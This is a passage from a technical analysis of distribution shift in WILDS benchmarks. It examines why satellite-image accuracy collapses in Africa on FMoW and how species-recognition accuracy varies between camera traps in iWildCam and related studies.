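On images from 2017, the second of the two OOD test years, pooled accuracy is 48.1%, which is 11.6 points below the ID score. The average across both years is 53.0%, so accuracy on the 2016 images must be higher than that. On the OOD validation images, from 2013–2016, the same models reach 59.5%, less than two points below their score on ID validation images. Koh and colleagues describe the decline as gradual. They checked for a sharp change when the WorldView-3 satellite sensor came into use in 2014 and found none.

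Worst-region accuracy starts to fall before the pooled score does. It drops from 59.2% on the ID validation images to 48.9% on the 2013–2016 validation images, while the pooled score hardly changes.

The 48.1% accuracy for 2017 combines all five regions, so it could come from lower accuracy everywhere or from a larger share of African images that year. If each region's accuracy had stayed at its two-year average, about a third of the 2017 images would have to be African to lower the combined accuracy that far. That is nearly three times Africa's share of the whole test set, so falling accuracy probably explains at least part of the decline.

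### Training on some of the later images

The mixed-to-test comparison is meant to check whether later African images are simply harder to classify. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training set with images from 2013–2018 that are not in the test set, and trained the same network again with three seeds.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | Mixed training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
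| ID test, pooled | 59.7 | 59.0 | −0.7 |
| ID test, worst region | 58.3 | 56.9 | −1.4 |
| OOD test, pooled | 53.0 | 57.4 | +4.4 |
| OOD test, 2017 only | 48.1 | 54.3 | +6.2 |
| OOD test, worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 | +16.3 |

Mixed training, which includes later images, raises worst-region accuracy on the later test images by 16.3 points, about four times the pooled gain of 4.4 points. The published result does not name the worst region under mixed training, but no region scored below 48.6%, so accuracy in Africa rose by at least 16.3 points. Africa makes up about a ninth of the test set, so the other regions gained at most about three points on average.

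Most of the African shortfall is due to the shift to later images. On those images, the worst region is 20.7 points behind the pooled score under standard training and 8.8 points behind under mixed training. The difference in worst-region accuracy between the two test sets also shrinks, from 26.0 points to 8.3. Koh and colleagues write that this difference shrinks to 16.3 points, but 16.3 is how much mixed training raises worst-region accuracy on the later images.

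The improvement comes with a drop of less than a point in pooled accuracy on the earlier images, although the mixed model trained on only half as many images from those years. One network can evidently handle both periods, so the standard model's failure in Africa doesn't come from a lack of capacity.

Accuracy in the worst region is still almost nine points below the pooled score, and the cause can't be determined from this comparison. African images from these years may be somewhat harder to classify. But half of the mixed training set is still old, and Koh and colleagues point out that a model fitted to both periods may do worse on the new one than a model trained only on new data. They could not test this directly because there are too few later images for a training set of the same size.

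It is also unclear which feature of the later images helped most. Africa probably makes up a larger share of the images after 2013 than before, judging by the limit on its share of the ID test set. If so, the mixed training set contains more African images as well as more recent ones, and either change could have raised the score.

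## Why does accuracy collapse in Africa but not in Oceania?

A shortage of African training images can't by itself explain the collapse in accuracy there. Africa has the second-smallest number of training images of the five regions, according to Miller and colleagues. But Oceania has the smallest, and on the later images the standard model scores higher there than anywhere else. The model also did well in Africa on images from the training years, after learning from the same African images.

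Accuracy in Oceania falls by about 11 points, although Koh and colleagues write that performance there does not drop. They suggest that infrastructure in Oceania is more similar to infrastructure in data-rich regions, so a model can apply what it learned from those regions. They add that Africa may be more distinct and may also have changed more between 2002 and 2018. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure the similarity or the change.

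Accuracy may hold up in Oceania because a suburb or a shopping mall in Australia or New Zealand, both wealthy countries, may look much like one in North America. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) lists how many image sequences, each a series of images of one place, the original dataset has from each country. Australia and New Zealand supply 2,570 of Oceania's roughly 2,655 sequences, or 97%, while Papua New Guinea supplies one.

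Africa has about 8,300 sequences from some 50 countries and territories. Around half come from Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has 383, fewer than New Zealand's 465. The model therefore has relatively few images for a much more varied region. These counts combine all years, so they don't show whether the mix of African countries changed over time.

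### A different mix of buildings

Label shift could lower accuracy in Africa even if the model recognized each type of building as well there as elsewhere. Koh and colleagues found that the mix of classes in Africa differs greatly from the mix in other regions, with far fewer recreational facilities and far more single-unit residential buildings (houses for one household). They suggest that this difference may partly explain the drop in accuracy.

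The effect follows from how accuracy adds up over classes. If p(y) is the share of images in class y, and a(y) is the share of those images that the model labels correctly, then

accuracy = Σ_y p(y) × a(y)

When the buildings in each class look the same as before, a(y) stays fixed, but overall accuracy still changes with p(y). In this invented example, houses replace many of the recreational facilities:

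| Class | Accuracy within the class | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational facility | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Place of worship | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Single-unit residential | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| All images | | 71% correct | 54% correct |

Accuracy falls by 17 points, although the model is no worse at any of the three classes.

This can only happen if some classes are harder than others. Li and colleagues found that the standard DenseNet's error rate on FMoW differs greatly between classes. They also used images from the training years to estimate how high the average loss could be in a subgroup of a given size. The estimate rose sharply when they defined subgroups by class as well as by region and year. A model can therefore have serious weaknesses on particular classes that stay hidden while those classes are rare.

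But a difference between Africa and the rest of the world can't explain a fall over time. If African images had always shown many houses and few recreational facilities, that would have lowered the early score as much as the late one, so the explanation requires a change within Africa. Koh and colleagues compared images from before 2013 with those from 2013 onward and found no comparably large difference. However, they combined all regions, so they could easily have missed a large change in Africa.

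### The class mix within Africa

Two later papers looked at Africa separately, and both found that its class mix had changed. Li and colleagues counted the African images in each class and found many single-unit and multi-unit residential images in the 2016–2018 test set that had no equivalent in the earlier data. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) tracked the ten most common classes year by year. In Africa, the share of places of worship fell and the share of single-unit residential buildings rose, with a marked increase in 2014. The worldwide mix of these classes changed slowly.

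The timing fits the accuracy figures fairly well, since worst-region accuracy was already lower on the 2013–2016 images.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy in a study of federated learning, in which separate participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They treated each region as a participant. Each region received up to 1,000 images at a time, first from 2002–2009 and then from each year up to 2017. After each step, they tested the models on the next year's images. After the 2014 change, a single model for the whole world reached 48% accuracy in Africa and 66% elsewhere. Unlike the standard WILDS model, this model had trained on images from recent years, and its task was easier because it had only ten classes.

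The paper's method, FedDrift, maintains several models and assigns each region the one with the lowest loss on its newest images. If even the best model has become much worse for a region, FedDrift creates a new one for that region. Over all regions and years, FedDrift averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the single model. In 2014 it switched Africa to a model trained on Oceania. Africa kept this model in 2015 and then had its own in 2016 and 2017.

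Jothimurugesan and colleagues take the pairing as confirming the WILDS paper's idea that a model could transfer knowledge between regions with similar economies and infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with that paper's other suggestion, that Oceania does well because it resembles the data-rich regions more than Africa does. The pairing may have a simpler cause. If houses were also common in the images from Oceania, a model trained there would tend to predict that label, which would improve its accuracy in Africa once houses became common there too. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

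### How much the class mix can explain

Jothimurugesan and colleagues describe the change in FMoW as label shift, meaning that the classes change in frequency but the images within each class look the same. They show that the frequencies changed, but not that African houses looked the same before and after 2014.

If accuracy within each class is fixed, a change in the class mix also can't push overall accuracy below that of the hardest class, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the class accuracies. In the invented example, it couldn't fall below 40%, even if every image showed a house.

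Christie and colleagues' results roughly indicate where this limit lies on the real data. They trained a DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the WILDS model, and tested it on individual images from all regions. Its F1 scores were 0.87 for recreational facilities, 0.63 for single-unit residential buildings, 0.58 for places of worship and 0.40 for multi-unit residential buildings. If the later African images were all residential, half single-unit and half multi-unit, these scores would average about 0.52, compared with an actual accuracy of 32.3% in Africa.

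The comparison is loose, because F1 also counts false positives and Christie and colleagues trained on images from all years. But it suggests that a shift toward housing would not explain the collapse on its own if the model recognized African housing as well as housing elsewhere. Either the model was already bad at African houses, which would have had little effect on the early score while they were rare, or its accuracy on buildings of the same class fell after 2013. Comparing accuracy on African houses in the two periods would show which, but none of these papers reports it.

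### Changed images or changed labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide a drop in performance between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and labels. Let P be the early data and Q the late data. For an image x, R_P(x) is the model's average error on images like x in the early data, and R_Q(x) is the same for the late data. Comparing the two only makes sense for images that occur in both periods, so the method uses a shared distribution S that gives most weight to such images:

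s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) measure how common x is in each period. The total increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

E_S means an average over S, and E_P and E_Q mean averages over P and Q. The first part is large if hard images that already occurred in the early data have become more common. The middle part measures the effect of a changed relation between image and label, with the images held fixed. The last part is large if the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in the early data.

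To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which period an image comes from, and give more weight to images whose period it can't predict confidently. For FMoW, they use features from the model's last layer instead of the images. They apply the method to the standard ERM model and to DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which also uses unlabeled later images and is trained to make features from the two periods indistinguishable.

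| Source of the drop | ERM, points lost | DANN, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard images already seen in the early data | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and labels | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Images rare or absent in the early data | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

For ERM, the two input parts account for almost all of the drop. DANN greatly reduces both parts, as intended, but it loses about as much accuracy overall because its features predict the labels less well in the later period. A change in the class mix could cause this. If the later images contain more houses and DANN makes the features from the two periods look alike, some of the later houses must get features that belonged to other buildings.

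The near-zero middle part for ERM is consistent with label shift. If houses are recognizable as houses in both periods, a larger share of houses is a change in the images, and the method assigns its effect to the input parts. The same applies to a larger share of African images. Cai and colleagues note that the regional proportions differ between the early and late data.

The main limitation is that Cai and colleagues pooled all regions. The standard error of the middle part is 0.40 points, so a true pooled loss of about 0.7 points would be consistent with their estimate. If all of that loss came from Africa, which has a ninth of the images, the loss there would be about six points. It could be even larger, because S gives little weight to unfamiliar-looking images, and many of the later African images may look unfamiliar. A gain in another region could also cancel out a loss in Africa in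 the pooled estimate.

Cai and colleagues list other limits of the method, which compares only two datasets at a time and needs some overlap between them. It does not apply directly to F1 or worst-group score, so it can't directly decompose worst-region accuracy. The division between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary, and the results depend on the choice of features, as the contrast between ERM and DANN shows. They point out that the class label can replace the features, which would measure label shift directly. They report only the version with features for FMoW, so an analysis of African images by class would be a natural next step.

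### New satellites

The later images could also look different because new satellites took them. FMoW's images come from QuickBird-2, GeoEye-1, WorldView-2 and WorldView-3. The decline was gradual, with no sharp change when WorldView-3 came into use in 2014. Koh and colleagues conclude from this only that other causes are likely, and they recommend further work on sensors.

Their argument is weaker for Africa than for the pooled score, because a sudden African decline would hardly be visible there. The date doesn't establish a sensor effect either, because the class mix in Africa also changed markedly in 2014. A better reason to doubt a sensor effect is that satellites photograph the whole world, yet accuracy in Europe fell by only about three points. To explain that difference, WorldView-3 would have to supply a much larger share of the images in Africa than in Europe, or affect them differently.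 WILDS also shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which removes some of the difference in sharpness between satellites.

### New buildings or newly photographed ones

The increase in residential images after 2013 could reflect rapid construction, but it could also result from how FMoW's images were selected. Jothimurugesan and colleagues attribute the changing class mix to human activity and environmental processes. To build the dataset, Christie and colleagues took possible locations from maps made by volunteers, usually dropped those within 500 meters of each other, and capped the number of locations for classes with a very uneven geographic spread. Online workers then checked satellite images to confirm that each place matched its label. For the confirmed places, the researchers searched the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe and discarded about 30% of the candidate images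 as too cloudy.

A house that appears only in the later images may be new, or it may have stood for decades without a clear image in the archive. Li and colleagues say that data collection in Africa may be biased, but they leave the question to future research. Comparing early and late images of the same places would help distinguish new construction from changes in image coverage. This is possible for many locations in the original dataset, where about 79% of sequences contain more than one image.

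Christie and colleagues provide evidence that labels are tied to how and where the images were taken. They trained one model using only metadata, such as the date, the approximate location, the angle of the sun and the size of the box that annotators drew around the building. Its average F1 was only 0.19, but it reached 0.43 for single-unit residential buildings and 0.63 for flooded roads, compared with 0.30 on flooded roads for a model that used only the images. These results show that a class can be concentrated in particular places or conditions, but they can't show that collection methods changed in Africa, because they cover the whole world and don't identify which metadata helped.

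### Errors in the labels

If the later African images had more wrong labels, more of the model's correct answers would be marked wrong. *Hydra* (2018), a paper on classifying FMoW images, lists inaccurate annotations among the dataset's recurring problems. Christie and colleagues found that some objects are hard for people to identify from above. Their initial search returned 1,938 possible wind farm locations in the United States, but online workers rejected many of them, probably because thin towers are hard to see in satellite images. These findings don't include an error rate for Africa or for the later years.

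In the mixed-to-test comparison, training on some of the later images greatly improved worst-region accuracy on the same test labels. A model can't learn to predict random mistakes, so this improvement limits how much of the collapse random labeling errors can explain. A consistent change in how people labeled the images is harder to rule out. If annotators began to distinguish single-unit from multi-unit housing differently, for example, a model trained on some of the later images could learn the new rule.

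## How much does performance vary between cameras, and why?

Koh and colleagues report that the number of photos per camera trap in iWildCam ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The mean is about 629, more than three times the median, because busy cameras supply most of the dataset. The half of the cameras with the fewest photos supplies at most about 15% of it, since none of them has more than 194 photos.

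Pooled accuracy therefore mostly measures how a model does at busy cameras. Suppose a model labels 90% of photos correctly at one camera with 8,494 photos, and 50% at each of ten other cameras with 194 photos apiece. Its pooled accuracy is 83%, but the average of its eleven camera accuracies is 54%. An ecologist with a backlog of photos to sort would care about pooled accuracy, while someone about to install a new camera would care more about the average across cameras.

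The main published results for iWildCam don't give accuracy for each camera. Koh and colleagues score the 48 test cameras only as a group, and Miller and colleagues do the same in their trend plots, so neither paper shows how much accuracy differs between the best and worst test cameras.

Two other WILDS datasets have scores that take account of individual domains. For Amazon product reviews, Koh and colleagues use the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a model scores well only if it does well for about nine reviewers in ten. For photos of wheat fields, they calculate accuracy for each photo session and average the results, so every session counts equally, however many photos it has. Researchers could calculate similar scores for cameras, although many cameras have too few photos for a precise measurement.

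### Two random draws of new cameras

Koh and colleagues scored the same ERM models on two random sets of new cameras, one for validation and one for testing. This is the closest the benchmark results come to a comparison between cameras. The table also gives scores for the training cameras, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses.

| Set | Cameras | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
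| Validation, ID | training cameras | 82.5 (0.8) | 48.8 (2.5) |
| Test, ID | training cameras, other days | 75.7 (0.3) | 47.0 (1.4) |
| Validation, OOD | 32 new cameras | 62.7 (2.4) | 37.4 (1.7) |
| Test, OOD | 48 new cameras | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |

With ERM, accuracy is 8.9 points higher on the 48 test cameras than on the 32 validation cameras, but macro F1 is 6.4 points lower. The same pattern appears for every other training method in the comparison, so it comes from the cameras and their animals rather than from ERM.

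The measured effect of moving to new cameras also depends heavily on which cameras and days end up in each set. Accuracy is 4.1 points lower on new cameras than on training cameras in the test sets, and 19.8 points lower in the validation sets. For macro F1, the drops are 16.0 and 11.4 points. The standard deviations in the table don't include this uncertainty, because all three runs used the same cameras. Even the two sets of photos from training cameras, which differ only in the days they cover, are almost seven points apart in accuracy.

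Koh and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy partly to empty photos, which are less common at the validation cameras. For example, suppose a model correctly labels 90% of empty photos and 50% of animal photos at every camera. Its accuracy would be 63% if 32% of the photos were empty and 72% if 54% were, even though it recognizes animals equally well in both cases.

Macro F1 depends little on empty frames, because "empty" is only one class among many. It depends much more on which species appear, because it averages over only the classes present in the set. If a model has an average F1 of 37.4 over 50 classes, adding ten rare species that it never recognizes lowers its macro F1 to 31.2, but accuracy hardly changes if each of these species appears in only a few photos.

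A smaller part of the difference in macro F1 may come from tuning. The researchers chose the models' settings using the OOD validation cameras, which should slightly raise the scores there. Tuning can't explain why accuracy is lower on those same cameras.

### The precision of a score for one camera

With so few photos at a typical camera, its accuracy is hard to measure even if the labels are perfect. For n independent photos and a true accuracy of p, the 95% sampling margin is approximately

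1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At the median camera, with 194 photos and 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points in either direction. At the same accuracy, it would be 20 points with 20 photos and one point with 8,494. Accuracy at a camera with a single photo can only be 0% or 100%.

But the photos aren't independent, because camera traps take them in bursts. If the 194 photos came in bursts of three, and the model always classified all three photos in a burst correctly or all three incorrectly, they would give only as much information as about 65 independent photos. The margin of error would then be about 11 points.

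This also makes the lowest score among many cameras misleading. If a model's true accuracy were 70% at each of 48 cameras, and each camera had 194 independent photos, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 63% and the highest around 77% by chance alone. With the bursts of three, the lowest would be around 57%. A worst-camera score for iWildCam would need a minimum number of photos per camera, or some correction for chance, before it could show that a model really fails at some cameras.

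### New cameras in the same region

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) built an early controlled test of how well models generalize to new cameras. They chose 20 camera locations at random from a larger collection in the American Southwest, with 57,868 photos in 15 animal classes plus empty frames. Keeping to one region let them test models on much the same animals against different backgrounds.

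The study assigned ten locations to training, nine to testing and one to validation. At the ten training locations, it used photos from even-numbered days for training and photos from odd-numbered days for testing. Splitting the photos at a single cutoff date had made the test harder, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. Alternating days mostly avoided this effect.

The classifier was an Inception-v3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows its error rates, excluding empty frames, on whole photos and on photos cropped to a box around the animal.

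| Error rate (%) | Training locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photos | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

For whole photos, the error rate more than doubled at new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the test sets from familiar and new locations, so Beery and colleagues concluded that a change in the mix probably didn't cause the gap. They also estimated that a classifier would need about 20 times as many training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations as at familiar ones.

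Cropping, which removes most of the background, cut the gap from 22 to 11 points. But the error rate on cropped photos still more than doubled, so some of the difficulty must come from what remains in the crop, including the animal's pose, the lighting and a little of the background.

Models were better at detecting animals at new locations than at identifying them, relative to how they did at training locations. On a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 100, a model that only drew boxes around animals scored about 77 at training locations and 70 to 71 at new ones. When the researchers used its most confident detection from each burst of photos, it scored about 85 at both, with almost no gap. Many later systems first use a general detector to find the animal and then a classifier to name it.

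Beery and colleagues pooled the nine new locations in these results, so the experiment measures how much performance drops on average when a model is moved to new locations, but not how much the drop varies between cameras.

### Accuracy at 546 single cameras

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, scored each camera separately. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, contains 546 camera traps from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 photos taken over at least six months. They divided each camera's photos into 30-day periods and merged periods that had fewer than 200 photos.

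One study tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images and text about living things that can recognize more than 800,000 species. The model turns a photo into a list of numbers, does the same for the name of each candidate species, and picks the name whose list best matches the photo's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training photos from the camera.

The score is balanced accuracy, which is the share of each species' photos that are labeled correctly, averaged over the species at that camera. Jeon and colleagues calculated it for each period and then averaged over periods. Like macro F1, it gives a rare species as much weight as a common one.

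BioCLIP 2's accuracy, with all species counted equally, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Each group makes up about three in ten of the cameras, and the model was nearly ready to use at those in the first group.

Jeon and colleagues tested the model under favorable conditions. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera, left out empty frames and photos with more than one species, and cropped each photo to a detected animal with some background around it. They also separately scored species with fewer than ten photos in a period. Performance could easily vary more between cameras in ordinary use.

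The model's average confidence at a camera was moderately correlated with its accuracy there, but many cameras didn't fit the pattern. Confidence alone therefore can't replace labeled photos from a camera for predicting how well the model will do there.

### What training on a camera's own photos gains and costs

An obvious remedy for a general model that does badly at one camera is to train it further on labeled photos from that camera. Jeon and colleagues tested this on 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores. After each period, they trained the model on all labeled photos so far and tested it on photos from the next period.

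| Balanced accuracy (%) | Average | Lowest camera | Highest camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8 | 55.8 | 97.7 |
| Ordinary training on past photos | 53.2 | 11.4 | 77.1 |
| Recommended training on past photos | 82.2 | 70.1 | 98.7 |
| Recommended training on photos from all periods | 90.4 | 82.0 | 98.7 |

Ordinary training made the model worse at all 20 cameras, by 23 points on average. At one camera, balanced accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. At several others it ended at exactly 50.0%, 33.3% or 25.0%, the scores a model would get by giving every photo the same label at a camera with two, three or four species. Some models may therefore have learned little more than which animal was most common, although averaging over several periods could also produce these scores.

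Species are very unevenly represented at a single camera. On average across the 546 cameras, the two most common species supply about 71% of the photos. The two rarest have about 49 photos between them, compared with about 4,500 for the two most common.

The recommended method makes two changes. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model fixed, so that it keeps more of what it already knew. The second is a loss that takes the uneven counts into account. If n_c is the number of training photos of species c, and η_c is the model's raw score for that species, then the loss on a photo of species y is

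−log( n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(η_c) )

The counts in the formula already make common species more likely, so the raw scores don't need to favor them. At test time the researchers use the raw scores without the counts, which reduces the advantage of common species over rare ones. When they trained on photos from all periods, each change alone added less than a point, but the two together added much more.

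In Jeon and colleagues' table, the method does worse than the zero-shot model at five of the 20 cameras, by up to 6.7 points, although they write that it consistently does better. The average gain was 12.6 points at the ten cameras where the zero-shot model scored lowest, and close to zero at the other ten. The gap between the best and worst cameras shrank from 42 points to 29.

For the model trained on photos from all periods, the gap was only 17 points. Nobody could train it in practice, because it uses labeled photos from the future. But its scores suggest that much of the variation between these cameras comes from missing information about each site, rather than from photos that no model could recognize.

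Uneven species counts cause problems even without a change over time. When the researchers repeated ordinary training with photos from all periods at each of the 546 cameras, it still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of them. The recommended method reduced that number to 72.

The mix of species a camera photographs also changes over time. To measure this, Jeon and colleagues add up the absolute changes in each species' share of the photos from one period to the next, then average the sums over all pairs of consecutive periods. If a camera goes from 80% deer and 20% foxes to half of each, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum can range from 0, for no change, to 2, for a complete replacement of species. Two cameras that the researchers use as examples have averages of 0.12 and 0.77.

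A small amount of training may fit a model to one season. At eight cameras with more than a year of photos, average accuracy on later periods was 76.2% before any training, 73.1% when training stopped after the first quarter of the periods, and 82.7% when it stopped after three quarters. These figures cover different remaining periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the general pattern that a few weeks of photos can poorly represent the rest of the year.

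### A model with similar accuracy in three habitats

Some recent results seem to vary much less from place to place. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested DeepFaune-SSA, a model for 33 kinds of African animals, on photos from three countries that had supplied none of its training data. The model uses MegaDetector to find the animal, then classifies the cropped image. On the same photos, Fergus also tested SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, and YOLOv10x, which finds and names animals in one step. The table compares DeepFaune-SSA with YOLOv10x.

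| Accuracy (%) | Namibia, desert | Kenya, savanna | Malawi, woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 91.3 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| YOLOv10x | 64.3 | 54.2 | 48.8 |

SpeciesNet's accuracy was only 34.2% in Malawi and 53.0% across all three countries. Fergus counted a correct but vague label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, as an error because it would not trigger an alert for a particular species. When SpeciesNet did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time.

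DeepFaune-SSA and YOLOv10x were trained on the same regional data, but accuracy varies between habitats by 1.9 points for DeepFaune-SSA and 15.5 points for YOLOv10x. The size of the variation therefore depends partly on the model. Most of YOLOv10x's errors were failures to detect the animal, which it missed in about a quarter of the photos, compared with 1.6% for DeepFaune-SSA.

Fergus takes the steady results as a sign that DeepFaune-SSA doesn't rely on the background of any one habitat. The results are consistent with that, but each figure combines many cameras, so large differences between cameras could average out within a habitat. The test was also easier than iWildCam in some respects, since it had no empty frames and limited each class to 1,000 photos per dataset, which kept common animals from dominating.

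The confidence intervals indirectly reflect how much accuracy varies between cameras. Fergus calculated them by repeatedly drawing whole camera sites at random, because photos from one camera aren't independent. The Namibian data has no site labels, so Fergus drew bursts instead. In Malawi, SpeciesNet's interval runs from 30.3% to 38.1%, a margin of about 3.9 points. If the 9,056 photos had been independent, the margin would have been about one point. They estimate accuracy in this woodland only about as precisely as 570 independent photos would.

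For DeepFaune-SSA in Malawi, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, but it would be 0.6 if the photos were independent. Both models' margins are wider because photos from the same camera resemble each other and because the models do better at some cameras than at others. These two effects can't be separated using the intervals alone, but accuracy probably varies more between cameras for SpeciesNet.

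Earlier tests at new sites also gave mixed results. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whytock and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on photos from 227 new camera stations in Gabon. A model that Tabak and colleagues trained on photos from the United States reached 81.8% on Canadian photos of the same species. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues have no comparable result for their own model of British mammals, because they tested it on photos from the same sites as its training data.

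### Backgrounds and habitats

A model can use a camera's background as an unreliable shortcut, but some of the background is useful. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) distinguish details unrelated to the animal, such as whether a scene has two trees or three, from signs of habitat. An elephant is plausible in a dry savanna but almost impossible in a Guatemalan forest. Habitat can be essential for identifying an animal that is blurred or half hidden.

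They tested the role of backgrounds by pasting animals from iWildCam's training photos into other scenes:

1. Take a training photo that shows an animal, together with a mask marking which pixels belong to it.
2. Cut out the animal.
3. Pick a random empty photo from the training cameras.
4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the original species label.

Empty photos stay unchanged, as do photos for which no suitable background exists. Backgrounds are plentiful because 48,021 of the 129,809 training photos are empty.

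Gao and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the background. The first allows any empty photo. The second allows only empty photos from cameras that also recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. The third allows only photos from the same country, using location data that exists for about half of the cameras. They trained a ResNet-50 with each rule and measured its macro F1, averaging the final results over five runs.

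| Training photos | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds from cameras with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds from the same country | 49.3 | 36.7 | 12.6 |

Pasting animals onto any background raised macro F1 at new cameras by 4.5 points, so links between animals and specific backgrounds cause part of the lower performance there. Using only backgrounds from cameras that see the same species added another 1.8 points, and using backgrounds from the same country did about as well. This supports keeping animals in a similar habitat when changing the background.

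Breaking false links may not account for all of the gain, because more varied training photos can help in other ways. RandAugment, a general method that applies random changes to an image, raised macro F1 at new cameras to 33.3 without replacing any backgrounds. The best pasting rules scored about three points higher. For CLIP, a larger model pretrained on images and text, pasting raised macro F1 at new cameras by only two points, from 43.5 to 45.5.

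Most of the performance gap between familiar and new cameras remained after animals were pasted onto other backgrounds. Either backgrounds cause only a modest share of the gap, or pasting is an imperfect way to remove their influence. Automatic tools produce the masks used to cut out the animals, and the rules for choosing backgrounds don't match the time of day, so an animal photographed at night can end up in a sunlit scene. Gao and colleagues also pool results from the 48 test cameras, so it isn't known whether pasting helped all cameras about equally or mostly the worst ones.

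### The number of training cameras

Collecting more photos from the same cameras wouldn't necessarily break these false links. Gao and colleagues show this in a simplified mathematical setting, where a linear model predicts a number from features of the animal and of the camera's surroundings. Some features of the surroundings, like habitat, are relevant to the right answer, and the rest are not. Each camera has its own random values for both kinds.

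Let D be the number of training cameras and p the number of features that describe the surroundings. Let E be the extra error of a model that ignores the surroundings altogether, compared with the best possible linear model. If D is smaller than p, the expected extra error of ordinary training at new cameras is at least

E × (1 − D/p)

For example, the bound is 0.76E with 243 cameras and 1,000 such features. The result assumes unlimited photos from every camera, so only more cameras can lower the bound.

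A small set of cameras contains accidental patterns. If the only two savanna cameras both face a fallen log, the model can treat the log as a sign of savanna. Adding a third savanna camera without a log would weaken that association, whereas more photos from the same two cameras would strengthen it.

Replacing the irrelevant features with random values, as pasting is meant to do, leaves the model with only the habitat features to learn. Its extra error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough cameras. A model that ignores the surroundings completely has an extra error of E no matter how many cameras it trains on, because it also discards the habitat features. This setting is far simpler than species recognition, and nobody knows what p would be for real photos, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't predict a score.

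### Viewpoint, lighting and the animals at each camera

Cameras differ in lighting and in the angle from which they photograph animals, and pasting an animal into a new scene changes neither. In the photos that Beery and colleagues show, two cameras use infrared light at night and a third uses a white flash. One camera may photograph whole animals from a distance, while another may catch only a flank or a tail as the animal passes close by. Beery and colleagues describe a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose at a new location, which the classifier labeled a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

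Night photos also caused many of DeepFaune-SSA's errors. Fergus found that the model most often confused animals of similar shape, such as an impala and a common duiker, and that these mistakes often occurred in infrared photos. A camera on a path used mainly after dark could therefore have a low score even if its background were ordinary.

Each camera also has its own mix of animals. Beery and colleagues found that a few species dominated each of their 20 locations, but the mix differed between locations. As with the changing mix of buildings in Africa, this can raise or lower a camera's accuracy even if the model identifies each species equally well at every camera.

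The StreamTrap scores rule out part of this explanation because they use balanced accuracy, which gives every species at a camera the same weight. Having many photos of an easy species doesn't raise a camera's score, so the large differences that Jeon and colleagues found can't come only from how common each species is. They could still depend on which species are present, since a deer and a turkey are easier to tell apart than two kinds of antelope. They could also depend on the number of species, since a model can make fewer kinds of mistake at a camera with three species than at one with twenty.

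## Do single regions and cameras follow the pooled trend?

A region that scores below the rest of the world may only lag, meaning that its accuracy still rises with ID accuracy. Choosing the model with the best ID score then helps that region too. A region diverges if its accuracy no longer tracks ID accuracy, or falls as ID accuracy rises, and choosing a model by ID score then makes no difference there or lowers accuracy.

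A pooled line can hide both cases. The invented example below has four models and one region with a ninth of the test images, roughly Africa's share of the FMoW OOD test set. Outside the region, each model's OOD accuracy is four percentage points below its ID accuracy. The numbers in parentheses are on the probit scale.

| Model | ID accuracy | Region, if it lags | Region, if it diverges | Pooled, if it lags | Pooled, if it diverges |
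|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (−0.25) | 20% (−0.85) | 35% (−0.39) | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| B | 50% (0) | 27% (−0.60) | 32% (−0.47) | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| C | 60% (0.25) | 36% (−0.35) | 29% (−0.55) | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| D | 70% (0.52) | 47% (−0.08) | 26% (−0.64) | 63.9% | 61.6% |

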